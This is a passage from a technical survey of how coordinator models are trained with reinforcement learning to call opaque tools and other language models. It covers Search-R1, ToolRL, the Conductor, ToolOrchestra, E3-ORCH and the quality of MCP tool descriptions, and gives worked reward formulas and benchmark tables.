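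GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a successful attempt contains three good calls and a pointless one, it reinforces all four. It can separate them only by averaging over many groups, in which good calls occur more often in successful attempts than pointless ones do. This credit assignment is crude, and it is as vulnerable to spurious chains as search and imitation are, since Chain B for *Red Harbour* would receive a full reward.

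If all four attempts fail, every reward is 0. Each reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero (a small constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero), and the coordinator learns nothing from the task. The same happens when every attempt succeeds.

Groups without any success are the main danger on hard tasks. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0001. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is

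1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁸ ≈ 0.0008.

On average, only one group in 1,250 contains a success, and the computation and agent calls for the others are wasted. A single success among eight attempts counts heavily, with an advantage of about +2.6, compared with about −0.4 for each failure. Making more attempts per task makes a success more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per task than other methods, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

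A strong pretrained model helps much more, because the success rates of the steps in a chain multiply. Five steps that each succeed about 16% of the time give an overall success rate of 0.0001. If pretraining raises the rate per step to 70%, about 17% of attempts succeed, and 77% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. Unlike CommaQA's search, a pretrained model starts with the calls that a sensible writer would make. This helps less when an agent accepts only unusual wording or has abilities that its description omits.

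### Search-R1

Jin and colleagues tested whether a coordinator could learn to search when rewarded only for its final answer. They instructed the coordinator to reason, to write a query between two markers when it lacked knowledge, and to write its answer between two other markers. The search engine returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the coordinator could take up to four actions. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the correct one exactly and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the coordinator searched or how good its queries were.

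They trained on two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested on both and five others. These are the average percentages of correct answers for the seven-billion-parameter model, with Search-R1 trained using PPO. The averages for the two groups of question sets are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Three general sets | Four multi-step sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
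| Prompting to alternate reasoning and search | 33.4 | 14.5 | 23.9 |
| One search with the original question | 44.2 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 34.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 52.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |

All the search methods used the same engine, so the difference between them comes from how the model used it. The gain over a single search is largest on multi-step questions, where a good second query depends on the first results. The model also searched more as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for searching.

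One test question is about the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume "Curious". The model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found that the singer was Britney Spears, and searched for her birthplace, which gave McComb, Mississippi. It then ran another search on McComb before answering. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as self-verification. It may equally be a habit that training never discouraged, since the reward is the same with or without the extra search.

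The table also suggests how noisy the reward is. After training without a search engine, the model could answer more than a quarter of the questions from memory. A reward for answering one of these questions is therefore weak evidence that the model searched well.

The quality of the replies affected training too. The average was 43.1% with three passages per search, 40.0% with five, and 37.5% with one. Jin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages discourage a model from relying on the search engine at all. An agent that is useful but often wrong might also discourage a model from relying on it.

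GRPO learned faster than PPO in these experiments but was less stable, and its reward collapsed in long runs. With the seven-billion-parameter base model, GRPO averaged 35.0% and PPO 43.1%. In the other three comparisons at the two smaller sizes, GRPO averaged about one point higher. The base model did worse with larger groups, scoring 41.0% with single attempts (where GRPO reduces to a simpler method called REINFORCE), 36.3% with groups of three, and 35.0% with groups of five. More attempts per task raise the chance of a success, but here they also seem to have made collapse more likely.

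*ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also used GRPO to train a model to search without any examples of reasoning steps. The agent in both papers was a search engine, and for Search-R1 the researchers could call it without paying a provider. Search-R1's main training run had 500 steps of 512 attempts each, or 256,000 in total, and most of these may have included several searches. Training against a commercial agent would mean paying for each call.

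### Rewards for correct calls

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue in *ToolRL* that a reward for the final answer is too coarse when a model has many tools with many parameters. They reward each call for how closely it matches a correct one. This requires more supervision than rewarding only the final answer, because the training data must contain the correct calls.

The reward gives 1 point for the right format and between −3 and 3 points for correctness, based on how many tool names, parameter names and parameter values match. For a weather tool with two parameters, city and date, a perfect call scores 1 for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 1 for each of the two values, or 4 in total. If the model gets only the date wrong, it scores 3 out of 4, which the formula 6 × (3/4) − 3 converts to a correctness reward of 1.5. An all-or-nothing reward would give −3 for the same mistake.

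Qian and colleagues used GRPO to train models on 4,000 examples from three existing datasets, with four attempts per example. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate the correct outputs. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a broad test of tool calls.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Partial credit | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
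| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 36.0 |

Reinforcement learning with partial credit beat imitation on the three Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. Partial credit mattered most for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and for Llama. These two may rarely have produced a perfect call early in training, so they would often have had groups with no success. The skill also carried over to a test that counts only final answers. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, the smallest model rose from 20.8% to 44.0% with a web search tool, while the seven-billion-parameter model rose only from 69.6% to 72.0%.

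The basic weakness of this approach with an opaque agent is that somebody has to know the correct call, and nobody does if the agent's preferred wording is unknown. A question that would have produced a better reply loses points if it doesn't match the expected call. The reward also never depends on what the tool returns. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes a comparison system with the same limitation. It learned from calls that Anthropic's model Claude had made, without running any tools, and earned a reward for a call only if the name and all the arguments matched.

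Later systems have used different rewards. According to *MATCH* (2026), some keep a strict yes-or-no reward, one changes how strictly it gives partial credit as training proceeds, and others add penalties for needless calls. Adding to the reward can have side effects, as *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found with models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. With a reward for the final answer only, one model continued to benefit clearly from its calls, while the harm they caused declined. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool led to more calls on all kinds of questions, including those the model could already answer without it.

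### Training without task data

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a dataset by having a model write its own exercises. One copy of the model, the Generator, writes a user request, a list of available tools and the correct call. A second copy, the Solver, is given the request and the tools and tries to produce the call. The two copies take turns training with GRPO for three rounds.

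The Generator earns points for valid format, consistency and difficulty. An exercise is consistent if, for example, the tool in its answer is on the list and the values in the call appear in the request. To measure difficulty, the Solver tries each exercise eight times. The Generator gets the full difficulty reward if 25% to 75% of the tries succeed. The reward shrinks smoothly outside this range and is zero if every try fails. This directs the Generator towards tasks on which GRPO groups contain both successes and failures. After each round of Generator training, the software filters 10,000 exercises down to 2,000 for the Solver. The Solver earns partial credit much as in ToolRL.

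On five tests of tool calling, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less, rising from 44.0% to 48.5%. When the researchers only prompted the Generator for exercises instead of training it, the smaller model reached 41.7%. It reached 30.4% when both roles shared one set of weights.

Acikgoz and colleagues also report that Tool-R0 beat training on existing datasets, the best of which gave 46.1%. But the models trained on those datasets learned by imitation. ToolRL had already shown reinforcement learning beating imitation by more than five points when both used the same data, with a model of this size but on a different test. Tool-R0's small lead may therefore come from its training method rather than from better exercises.

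Tool-R0 is also further from real agents than its results suggest, because the Generator invents the tools and no tool ever runs. The Solver learns to read a description and fill in a call, which is useful with any agent, but it cannot learn that a particular search engine ignores dates or that a particular database requires full names. The Generator and Solver are copies of the same model and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only a partial check on the exercises.

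*Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a coordinator to diagnose chest X-rays by consulting real tools, a fixed set of pretrained diagnostic models that make mistakes on different images. Training requires only the correct diagnosis. If y is 1 when the disease is present and 0 when it is not, and the coordinator's final estimate is p, the main reward is 1 − (p − y)². An estimate of 0.8 for a patient who has the disease earns 0.96. The coordinator gets this reward only if at least one tool has returned a valid result, so it cannot earn it by guessing from the image alone.

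The coordinator also gains 0.1 when it is right and most of the tools it consulted are wrong, and loses 0.1 when it is wrong and most of them are right. Gan and colleagues found that the coordinator learns little about combining tools from images on which all the tools are right or all are wrong, so they trained it more often on images that only some tools got right. They report average gains of 7.5% in accuracy and 6.8% in F1 over a range of alternatives, including the individual tools. Their sampling rule depends on knowing which tools were right, which is easy when each tool answers the whole question, but in a chain of calls the correct intermediate replies are usually unknown.

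### When the coordinator is closed as well

The policy gradient places no requirements on the agents, but it requires access to the coordinator's weights. Many of the strongest models are available only as paid services, so their users cannot train them this way. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) instead propose changing how the user selects among a closed model's attempts.

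They start from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal trained model would produce each trajectory with a probability proportional to

p(trajectory) · exp(R / β),

where p is the original model's probability, R the total reward, and β the strength of the penalty. This amounts to the original model's behaviour with successful trajectories made more frequent, and a user can approximate it by sampling. The closed model runs several attempts in parallel. A small separate model, which has learned from earlier attempts to predict future reward, scores each one while it is still in progress. At certain steps, the software drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones.

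Hwang and colleagues tested the method on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game. It did better than prompting alone and, with enough parallel attempts, better than models trained with GRPO. The method shifts computation from training to use, since every new task requires several attempts. It also has to copy attempts partway through. This is easy in a simulation, but a call to an outside agent may already have bought a ticket or sent a message, and dropping the attempt does not undo that.

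## Coordinators trained to direct other models

The policy gradient requires only an agent's replies, so a small coordinator can learn to direct far larger models that belong to other companies. Several research groups have tried this since late 2025. Their agents are mostly language models, which accept almost any question in any wording, so the coordinator seldom has to search for a valid input, which it had to do in CommaQA. It has to learn which model is good at what, how to divide the work, and when a stronger model is worth its price.

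### A plan written in advance

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter coordinator to direct seven agents. Three are closed models available only through a paid interface: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The other four agents use three open models with about 30 billion parameters each, one of which appears twice, with and without extended reasoning.

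The Conductor reads a task, reasons briefly, and writes the whole decomposition as three lists. For a programming task about counting certain parts of an array, the lists look roughly like this:

```
model_id    = [2, 0]
subtasks    = ["Find an efficient algorithm for the count",
               "Write the previous agent's algorithm in Python"]
access_list = [[], ["all"]]
```

The first list gives the agents by number, and the second gives the text each one receives. The access list determines which earlier replies the software adds to an agent's context. Here agent 2 works without earlier replies, and agent 0 can read agent 2's algorithm. A plan may have up to five steps, and the last agent's reply becomes the final answer.

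The Conductor finishes the plan before any agent replies, so it cannot include a reply in a later question. In the Kill Bill example, it could not write "Tarantino" in the second question. The second agent would have to find the name in the first agent's reply and work out what to do with it, which a language model can do but a table-lookup program cannot.

The reward is 0 if the software cannot read the three lists, 0.5 if the plan runs but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is correct. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so 0.5 has a different effect from 0 only when some plans in the group are malformed. For example, rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The middle value is most useful early in training, when a group may contain some readable plans but no correct answers.

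Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. Training took 200 steps, each with four problems and 64 attempts per problem. This produced 51,200 plans, but problems were drawn only 800 times, so most came up at most once. To save money, the researchers limited the agents to short replies and minimal reasoning. Under the same limits, the finished Conductor costs about 2.4 cents per question on these kinds of task, which suggests that the agent calls for the whole training run cost about $1,200.

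The prompt also included four example plans from earlier training runs. Without them, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 64.3% to 54.9%. When the examples came from the same kinds of task as the training problems, the score was 58.3%, lower than with examples from other kinds of task. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that when an example fits the problem too closely, the Conductor copies its plan instead of trying alternatives.

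### What the Conductor gained from its agents

In the main comparison, the agents could reason and write at full length. The Conductor's training did not include the kinds of tasks in the three tests marked with an asterisk. All scores are percentages from 2025.

| Test | GPT-5 alone | Best single agent | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
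| RLPR (reasoning) | 42.2 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics)* | 90.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming)* | 32.8 | 37.5 | 37.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science)* | 82.3 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| Average | 74.78 | 75.82 | 77.27 |

The Conductor's average is 2.5 points higher than that of GPT-5, the best single agent overall. Sending each test to the agent that was best at it would have gained one of those points. The remaining gains are small in absolute terms. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so a 2.5-point gain there is less than one more correct answer, averaged over repeated runs.

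The gain was much larger under the tight limits used in training. On the four familiar kinds of task, the Conductor averaged 72.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best single agent. Extra computation explains only part of this difference. Letting each agent revise its answer up to five times raised the best average only to 64.5%, and allowing replies five times as long raised it to 67.6%. Mixture-of-Agents, an older method that puts the question to every agent and has one of them merge the answers, reached 62.1%. It did worse than the best single agent because wrong answers from weak models misled the model that merged them.

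Nielsen and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out what the Conductor had learned. In one, they replaced every agent with GPT-5. The Conductor then averaged 69.8% on the three unfamiliar tests, compared with 72.9% with all its original agents and 68.6% for GPT-5 alone. Most of the gain on these tests therefore came from using different models rather than from splitting up the work.

In the other experiment, they trained a Conductor that chose agents as before but gave them all the same instruction to solve the user's question. Its score fell by 5.7 points on LiveCodeBench and by less than one point on each of the other three familiar tests. The wording of the call hardly mattered for a short question to a capable model. Programming tasks have many constraints, and a specific instruction probably helps an agent follow them.

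Some of what the Conductor learned is unlikely to appear in any agent's description. On LiveCodeBench, it had Gemini and Claude plan the solution and GPT-5 write the code, which worked far better than having GPT-5 plan. On some BigCodeBench questions, GPT-5 did not follow the required output format when it made the final check, but a much smaller open model did the check correctly.

The Conductor learned all this from rewards, because its prompt identifies the agents only as "Model 0", "Model 1" and so on. Nielsen and colleagues left out the names so that preconceptions about well-known models wouldn't limit what the Conductor tried. However, its knowledge is tied to the numbers, and the prompt wouldn't show if a provider had replaced one of the models.

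A short second round of training offered the Conductor a random subset of the seven agents for each question, which made it less dependent on having all of them. With only the open models, it then scored almost 10% higher than Claude Sonnet 4 under the tight limits, and with only the closed models it did as well as before. But the subsets always came from the same seven agents, and an eighth would be labeled only "Model 7", which gives no information about it.

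Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that receives the final reply and can then write a second plan. This raised the score on BigCodeBench from 37.8% to 40.0%. The second plans used GPT-5 less and the other two closed models more, apparently in response to poor answers from GPT-5.

### The biases of a prompted coordinator

A strong model with good instructions did not match the trained Conductor. When Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same job and all seven agents, it averaged 60.0% on four tests, compared with 75.6% for the Conductor. It often gave weak models jobs they could not do, such as the final check. With only the three closed models to choose from, GPT-5 reached 70.0% as coordinator and Gemini 71.6%. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the gap to false preconceptions about the agents. But if the prompts were identical, as they say, GPT-5 also saw the agents only as numbers.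 Some of the gap may reflect that it could not tell which agent was which.

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) measured such biases. They gave the coordinator 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, and instructed it to get the best results at the lowest cost. It could call GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and two open Qwen models. With GPT-5 as coordinator, 98% of the calls went to GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. With the small open model Qwen3-8B as coordinator, 73% went to GPT-5.

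Su and colleagues see two biases in coordinators, one towards models from their own family and one towards the strongest agent regardless of cost. The evidence for the second is better. Qwen3-8B could call Qwen3-32B, a larger model from its family, but mostly did not. GPT-5's preference for GPT-5-mini could reflect the first bias or a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction about cost.

Whatever its cause, the preference lowered accuracy. With only basic tools such as web search and a code interpreter, GPT-5 answered 35.1% of the exam's questions correctly. When Su and colleagues added other models for it to call, its score fell to 21.2%. Across their three tests, it averaged 5.6 calls per task to GPT-5-mini and 2.7 to GPT-5, so much of its work went to a weaker model.

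### Rewards for cost and preference

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to direct other models, producing Orchestrator-8B. It makes one call at a time and reads each reply before deciding on the next, for up to 50 turns. They trained it using GRPO, with a reward based on correctness, cost, speed and the user's preferences.

For each attempt, the software records a list of numbers: how often the coordinator called each of the n agents, whether the answer was correct (1 or 0), the cost with a minus sign, and the time taken with a minus sign. It then rescales each entry Mₖ across all the attempts at the same task:

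M′ₖ = (Mₖ − lowest Mₖ) / (highest Mₖ − lowest Mₖ).

If an entry is the same in every attempt, M′ₖ is set to 0. The reward for a correct attempt is

R = p₁M′₁ + p₂M′₂ + … + pₙ₊₃M′ₙ₊₃,

and a wrong attempt gets 0. The weights p lie between 0 and 1 and represent what the user cares about.

Suppose four attempts cost 2, 4, 10 and 12 cents, and only the 4-cent and 10-cent attempts are correct. The user gives correctness a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5, and everything else 0. Cost is rescaled so that 12 cents counts as 0 and 2 cents as 1, which gives the correct attempts cost scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Their rewards are 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 and 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. The cheapest attempt gets nothing because its answer is wrong. If all four attempts were correct, the entry for correctness would drop out and the rewards would depend on cost alone. The coordinator can therefore still learn from a group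 in which every attempt succeeds, which would be impossible if the reward could only be 0 or 1.

The formula handles prohibitions less well. In one of the paper's examples, a company employee has confidential information on a server and wants to avoid outside services as far as possible. The weights for this preference are 1 for local search and for two open models that the company can run itself, and 0 for everything else, including correctness. Since no weight can be negative, a correct attempt isn't penalized for also sending text to an outside service, and unnecessary calls to the preferred agents can even raise its score. Orchestrator-8B scored higher than the other coordinators on a test of following preferences, but that test uses weights in the same way, so it doesn't count forbidden calls either.

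### Training tasks and descriptions

Orchestrator-8B was trained on ordinary questions with known answers and on 4,063 synthetic tasks in ten fields, such as railways, medicine and finance. For each field, a language model generated a database, tools for using it, and tasks with the correct tool calls. The software discarded a task if the correct calls produced an error, if language models could not solve it in eight tries, or if it required no calls.

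An attempt at a synthetic task succeeds if it leaves the database in the same state as the correct calls would, acts on the same entries, and mentions the required information. This is more lenient than ToolRL's reward, which compares the calls themselves, because different calls that reach the same result can also succeed. But whoever creates the task still has to know a correct sequence of calls, which is easy for an invented database and hard for another company's booking system.

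The coordinator gets its information about its agents from descriptions in its prompt. To describe an agent that is itself a language model, Su and colleagues had it attempt ten randomly chosen training tasks. They then gave the tasks, attempts and results to another language model, which wrote a summary. The summary for Qwen3-32B describes the model as strong in mathematics and biology but prone to errors in chemical names.

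Such a description is based on evidence rather than the owner's advertising, but ten tasks is a very small sample. If a model solves seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The summary for Qwen3-32B also includes judgements on at least seven subjects, each based on only one or two tasks.

During training, the software varied the available agents and their prices from task to task so that the coordinator would have to read this information instead of memorising it.

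### What training added

The table gives the November 2025 scores in per cent. FRAMES questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench tests customer service with tools. The cost is the average per question on the first two tests.

| Coordinator | Agents | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
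| GPT-5, prompted | tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

The last two rows compare the same small model before and after training, with the same agents. Training added 6.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and cut the cost by two thirds. Access to stronger models had already added 26 points without any training, so most of the final score comes from the agents.

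The lead over GPT-5 is small and was soon outdated. OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that result. The 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam is for questions without images. A year later, Anthropic reported 74.2% for a single model with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The comparison between the trained and untrained coordinator will probably stay informative for longer.

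Su and colleagues then replaced the models that Orchestrator-8B could call with a mostly new set, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and wrote descriptions for them by the same procedure. Its scores fell to 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, 73.8% on FRAMES and 48.8% on τ²-Bench, and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. But GPT-5 was no longer among the agents, and every other coordinator got worse too. Prompted Qwen3-8B scored 12.6%, 34.9% and 38.3%, so training improved scores more with the new agents than with the old ones. One of the new models, Gemma 3, had appeared in training in a different role, and the researchers had tried out all of them to write the descriptions. The result therefore shows that the coordinator can use an unfamiliar agent when given a description based on trying that agent out.

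### Comparing decisions from the same starting point

The Conductor and Orchestrator-8B each learn from a single reward for the whole attempt, so their credit assignment is crude. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit more finely. Its coordinator, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, divides a task into milestones, or intermediate goals, that it can check separately.

One task starts from a portrait in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, identified only by its accession number. The coordinator must find which of the clergymen who consecrated the portrait's subject as a bishop never became pope. The first milestone is to identify the subject, Cardinal Fernando Niño de Guevara, the second is to find the men who consecrated him, and the third is to check which of them became pope. For each milestone, the coordinator writes a plan that assigns steps to agents and states which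 steps depend on others. Independent steps, such as checking two of the men, can run at the same time. The coordinator chooses the next milestone only after reading the results of the last, so it can adjust its approach if the portrait shows someone unexpected.

In ordinary GRPO, the attempts at a task are independent. If one succeeds and another fails, the cause may be a better second milestone or a lucky reply at the start. Liu and colleagues use branching rollouts to separate these causes. The software picks a decision in a finished attempt, keeps everything before it, has the coordinator decide again, and runs the rest of the task again from there. It can branch at a milestone, or keep the milestone and branch at the plan. With the published settings, two initial attempts produce up to 16 branches. Differences between branches from the same point cannot come from earlier events, but they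 can still come from chance variation in the agents' later replies.

Each decision then has several continuations, and its main reward depends on how many succeed. The plain success rate would be misleading, because one success in one continuation would beat three in four. Liu and colleagues use a probability instead. They treat every possible success rate as equally likely at first and update this with the k successes seen in n continuations. The reward is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of an imaginary decision with no successes in n continuations:

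R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1).

B is the beta function, which for whole numbers is B(a, b) = (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!. For three successes in four continuations, k = 3 and n = 4, so

- B(4, 7) = 3! × 6! / 10! = 1/840,
- B(4, 2) = 3! × 1! / 5! = 1/20,
- R = 1 − 20/840 = 41/42, or about 0.976.

One success in a single continuation gives only 0.833, so the better-tested decision ranks higher. The rewards for all possible results with four continuations are:

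| Successes in four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.500 | 0.778 | 0.917 | 0.976 | 0.996 |

The first success raises the reward most, and the fourth hardly raises it. This suits hard tasks, where any success is valuable, better than yes-or-no questions, where a senseless decision that leads to the right answer half the time would typically earn 0.917. Normalising the rewards afterwards stretches the small differences at the top, but branching does not solve the problem of wrong chains reaching right answers.

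Two smaller rewards each have a tenth of the weight. One favours decisions that cost less than their alternatives from the same point, and the other favours plans that the software can run. Without the second reward, the share of plans that ran fell from 95.4% to 60.4%.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn. The figures are average scores in per cent, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent:

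| Version | Mathematics | Household and shopping tasks | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 |
| Independent attempts, no branches | 48.8 | 62.3 | 10.0 |
| Plain success rate as reward | 50.1 | 63.2 | 12.5 |
| One plan for the whole task, no milestones | 46.3 | 60.7 | 10.3 |

Milestones mattered more than branching in two of the three groups. Planning everything in advance, as the Conductor does, appears to hurt performance when the agents are weak and the tasks are long.

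Branching, like the method of Hwang and colleagues, requires a task that can be restarted from the middle, so it is hard to use with agents whose calls have lasting effects.

### New agents with labels attached

Liu and colleagues also tested the coordinator with agents it had not been trained with. In training it had two agents, called model_a and model_b. Both were Qwen2.5-7B, but model_b accepted twice as much text and had a higher price. The coordinator's prompt left out the models' real names and ranked the agents by ability and by cost.

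When the researchers replaced the agents with GPT-5-mini at evaluation, the coordinator still beat the ten or so alternatives on all seven tests. Across both sets of agents, it beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Adding a larger Qwen model to the original pair of agents raised the coordinator's score on GAIA, a set of research questions, from 20.5% to 23.1%. MasRouter, an earlier system that selects models and roles with trained classifiers, lost about eight points on average when it got the same extra agent.

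The coordinator did not have to discover that the new agent was stronger and more expensive, because this information was in the updated rankings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume these rankings are accurate and stable. The experiment is good evidence that a coordinator can act on correct rankings, but it does not show what happens when they are wrong.

### How much of the CommaQA problem remains

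Khot and colleagues asked for a coordinator that learns to combine agents it cannot inspect, using a small number of tasks and their final answers. The Conductor nominally meets this description. It was trained on 960 problems without annotated decompositions, and it had three agents whose weights are not public.

But its agents made learning far easier than CommaQA's do. Under the limits used in training, the seven agents working alone correctly answered an average of 54% of the test questions on the familiar kinds of task. A coordinator that passed each question unchanged to a random agent would be right about half the time, so nearly every group of 64 attempts would contain successes to learn from. In CommaQA the same behaviour would never succeed, because no agent can answer a whole question. Nielsen and colleagues also say that the Conductor avoided the usual difficulty of finding successful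 attempts because its agents were strong.

The agents also have most of their knowledge in common. GPT-5 and Gemini differ in skill, but neither has a table of film awards that the other lacks. So the Conductor could learn which model was better at each kind of task without having to find out which one had a particular fact.

E3-Orch comes closer in one respect, because its agents can do little alone. A single Qwen2.5-7B with the same tools answered 3.1% of the GAIA questions, compared with 20.5% under the trained coordinator, so breaking up the task clearly mattered. But the two agents used in training were copies of one model, so the coordinator had no difference in their knowledge to learn.

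*MAESTRO* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used more specialised agents. Its coordinator, a model with four billion parameters, answers questions about images with the help of five frozen models, including one for charts and one for medicine. In each call, the coordinator specifies a model, a prepared skill such as counting or geometry, and a question. It was trained on 9,200 examples with final answers, earning 1 point for a correct answer and losing 1 for a malformed attempt.

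Training raised the coordinator's average over ten tests from 52.7% to 70.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 69.3%. Its geometry score rose from 38.9% to 77.4%. Wu and colleagues then added two models and four skills without retraining the coordinator, which averaged 59.5% on four further tests, more than any of the closed models they compared it with. Some of the five original models are generalists that can answer many of the questions alone, so combining agents is still less necessary than in CommaQA.

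None of these papers reports a score on CommaQA's implicit or numeric sets, although such a test would be cheap.

### Commercial systems

Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind the Conductor, now sells a descendant of it. *Sakana Fugu* describes the product as a small language model that learns to call other language models and can also learn to call itself. Its agents include leading models from other companies, which are opaque to Sakana as well. *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* adds that customers can exclude particular providers or models, for example for privacy. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on random subsets of models to handle this situation. *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) describes a cheaper version with a larger pool of open and specialised models, and a more powerful one for complex tasks.

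Other companies build teams from their own models. Liu and colleagues name Anthropic's Claude Code agent teams, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the Agent Swarm of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They do not say how each system was trained, but they write that coordinators in general still depend largely on hand-written rules and prompts. The Claude Code teams are several sessions of the same product. A company that directs copies of its own model can inspect them, retrain them and run them without paying a competitor for each call, so it avoids much of the problem of opaque agents.

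Fugu's customers face that problem with Fugu itself. They call it as a single model through one interface, and it internally selects which other models to use and how to combine their replies.

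## Learning what an opaque agent can do

Nielsen and colleagues' Conductor learned about its agents through updates to its weights. A coordinator that is a closed model, or whose agents change every month, depends mainly on written descriptions of the agents instead, so several research groups have looked for ways to improve these descriptions automatically. People can also read a written description, correct it and give it to a different coordinator.

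### The quality of existing descriptions

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and an average below 3 counted as a "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of poor quality that is not necessarily an error.

| Problem | Share of descriptions (%) |
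|---|---|
| Limitations not stated | 89.8 |
| No guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3 |
| Parameters not explained | 84.3 |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1 |
| Examples missing or poor | 77.9 |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0 |

At least one of these problems affected 97.1% of the descriptions. For example, the full description of PayPal's invoice tool is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." The 23 servers that organisations such as PayPal, GitHub and Microsoft maintain themselves did not score significantly better than the 80 community servers.

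The 97.1% figure is strict because a description without good examples fails even if it is otherwise complete. Yet Hasan and colleagues found in a later experiment that leaving out examples did not significantly lower performance. A tool named airbnb_search failed the purpose criterion with scores of 3, 2 and 3, although its name makes its purpose fairly clear. Leaving out a tool's limitations is more serious, because a coordinator cannot easily guess them.

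Small gaps in a tool's description can also lead an agent to request far more data than it needs. One description of a stock-price tool mentions "start and end" but does not list them as parameters or give a date format. In Hasan and colleagues' illustration, a coordinator that needs prices from around last March uses the only parameter it understands, a general period, and downloads several years of data. When the description lists a start date and an end date in a fixed format, the coordinator requests only the days it needs.

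*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) attributes such mismatches to MCP letting providers write whatever they like. Some providers may write to attract calls, and Wang (2026) found in *Advertising to Agents* that praise alone makes models choose a tool more often.

### Condensing the existing text

The simplest remedy is to have a language model edit the documentation. *EASYTOOL*, by Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025), does this in two stages. ChatGPT first reduces the documentation to a short statement of the tool's purpose and functions. It then extracts the parameters and writes an example for each function. For an eBay product lookup, the example is a request for details of product 1954 in Germany, with the two parameter values for that request. The software runs the tool on these values to check that they work.

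This cut the average length of the documentation from 2,530 tokens to 748 on ToolBench, a large collection of web services, and from 3,881 to 103 on RestBench, a smaller collection. Much of the original text was web addresses, identifiers and other details that a coordinator doesn't need.

Condensing documentation helps when the useful information is there but hard to find. It cannot add a limitation that the documentation never mentioned, and the test run checks only the examples. When Hallinan and colleagues applied EasyTool to several chess tools that had identical documentation but behaved very differently, it produced almost identical descriptions.

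### Testing each tool on its own

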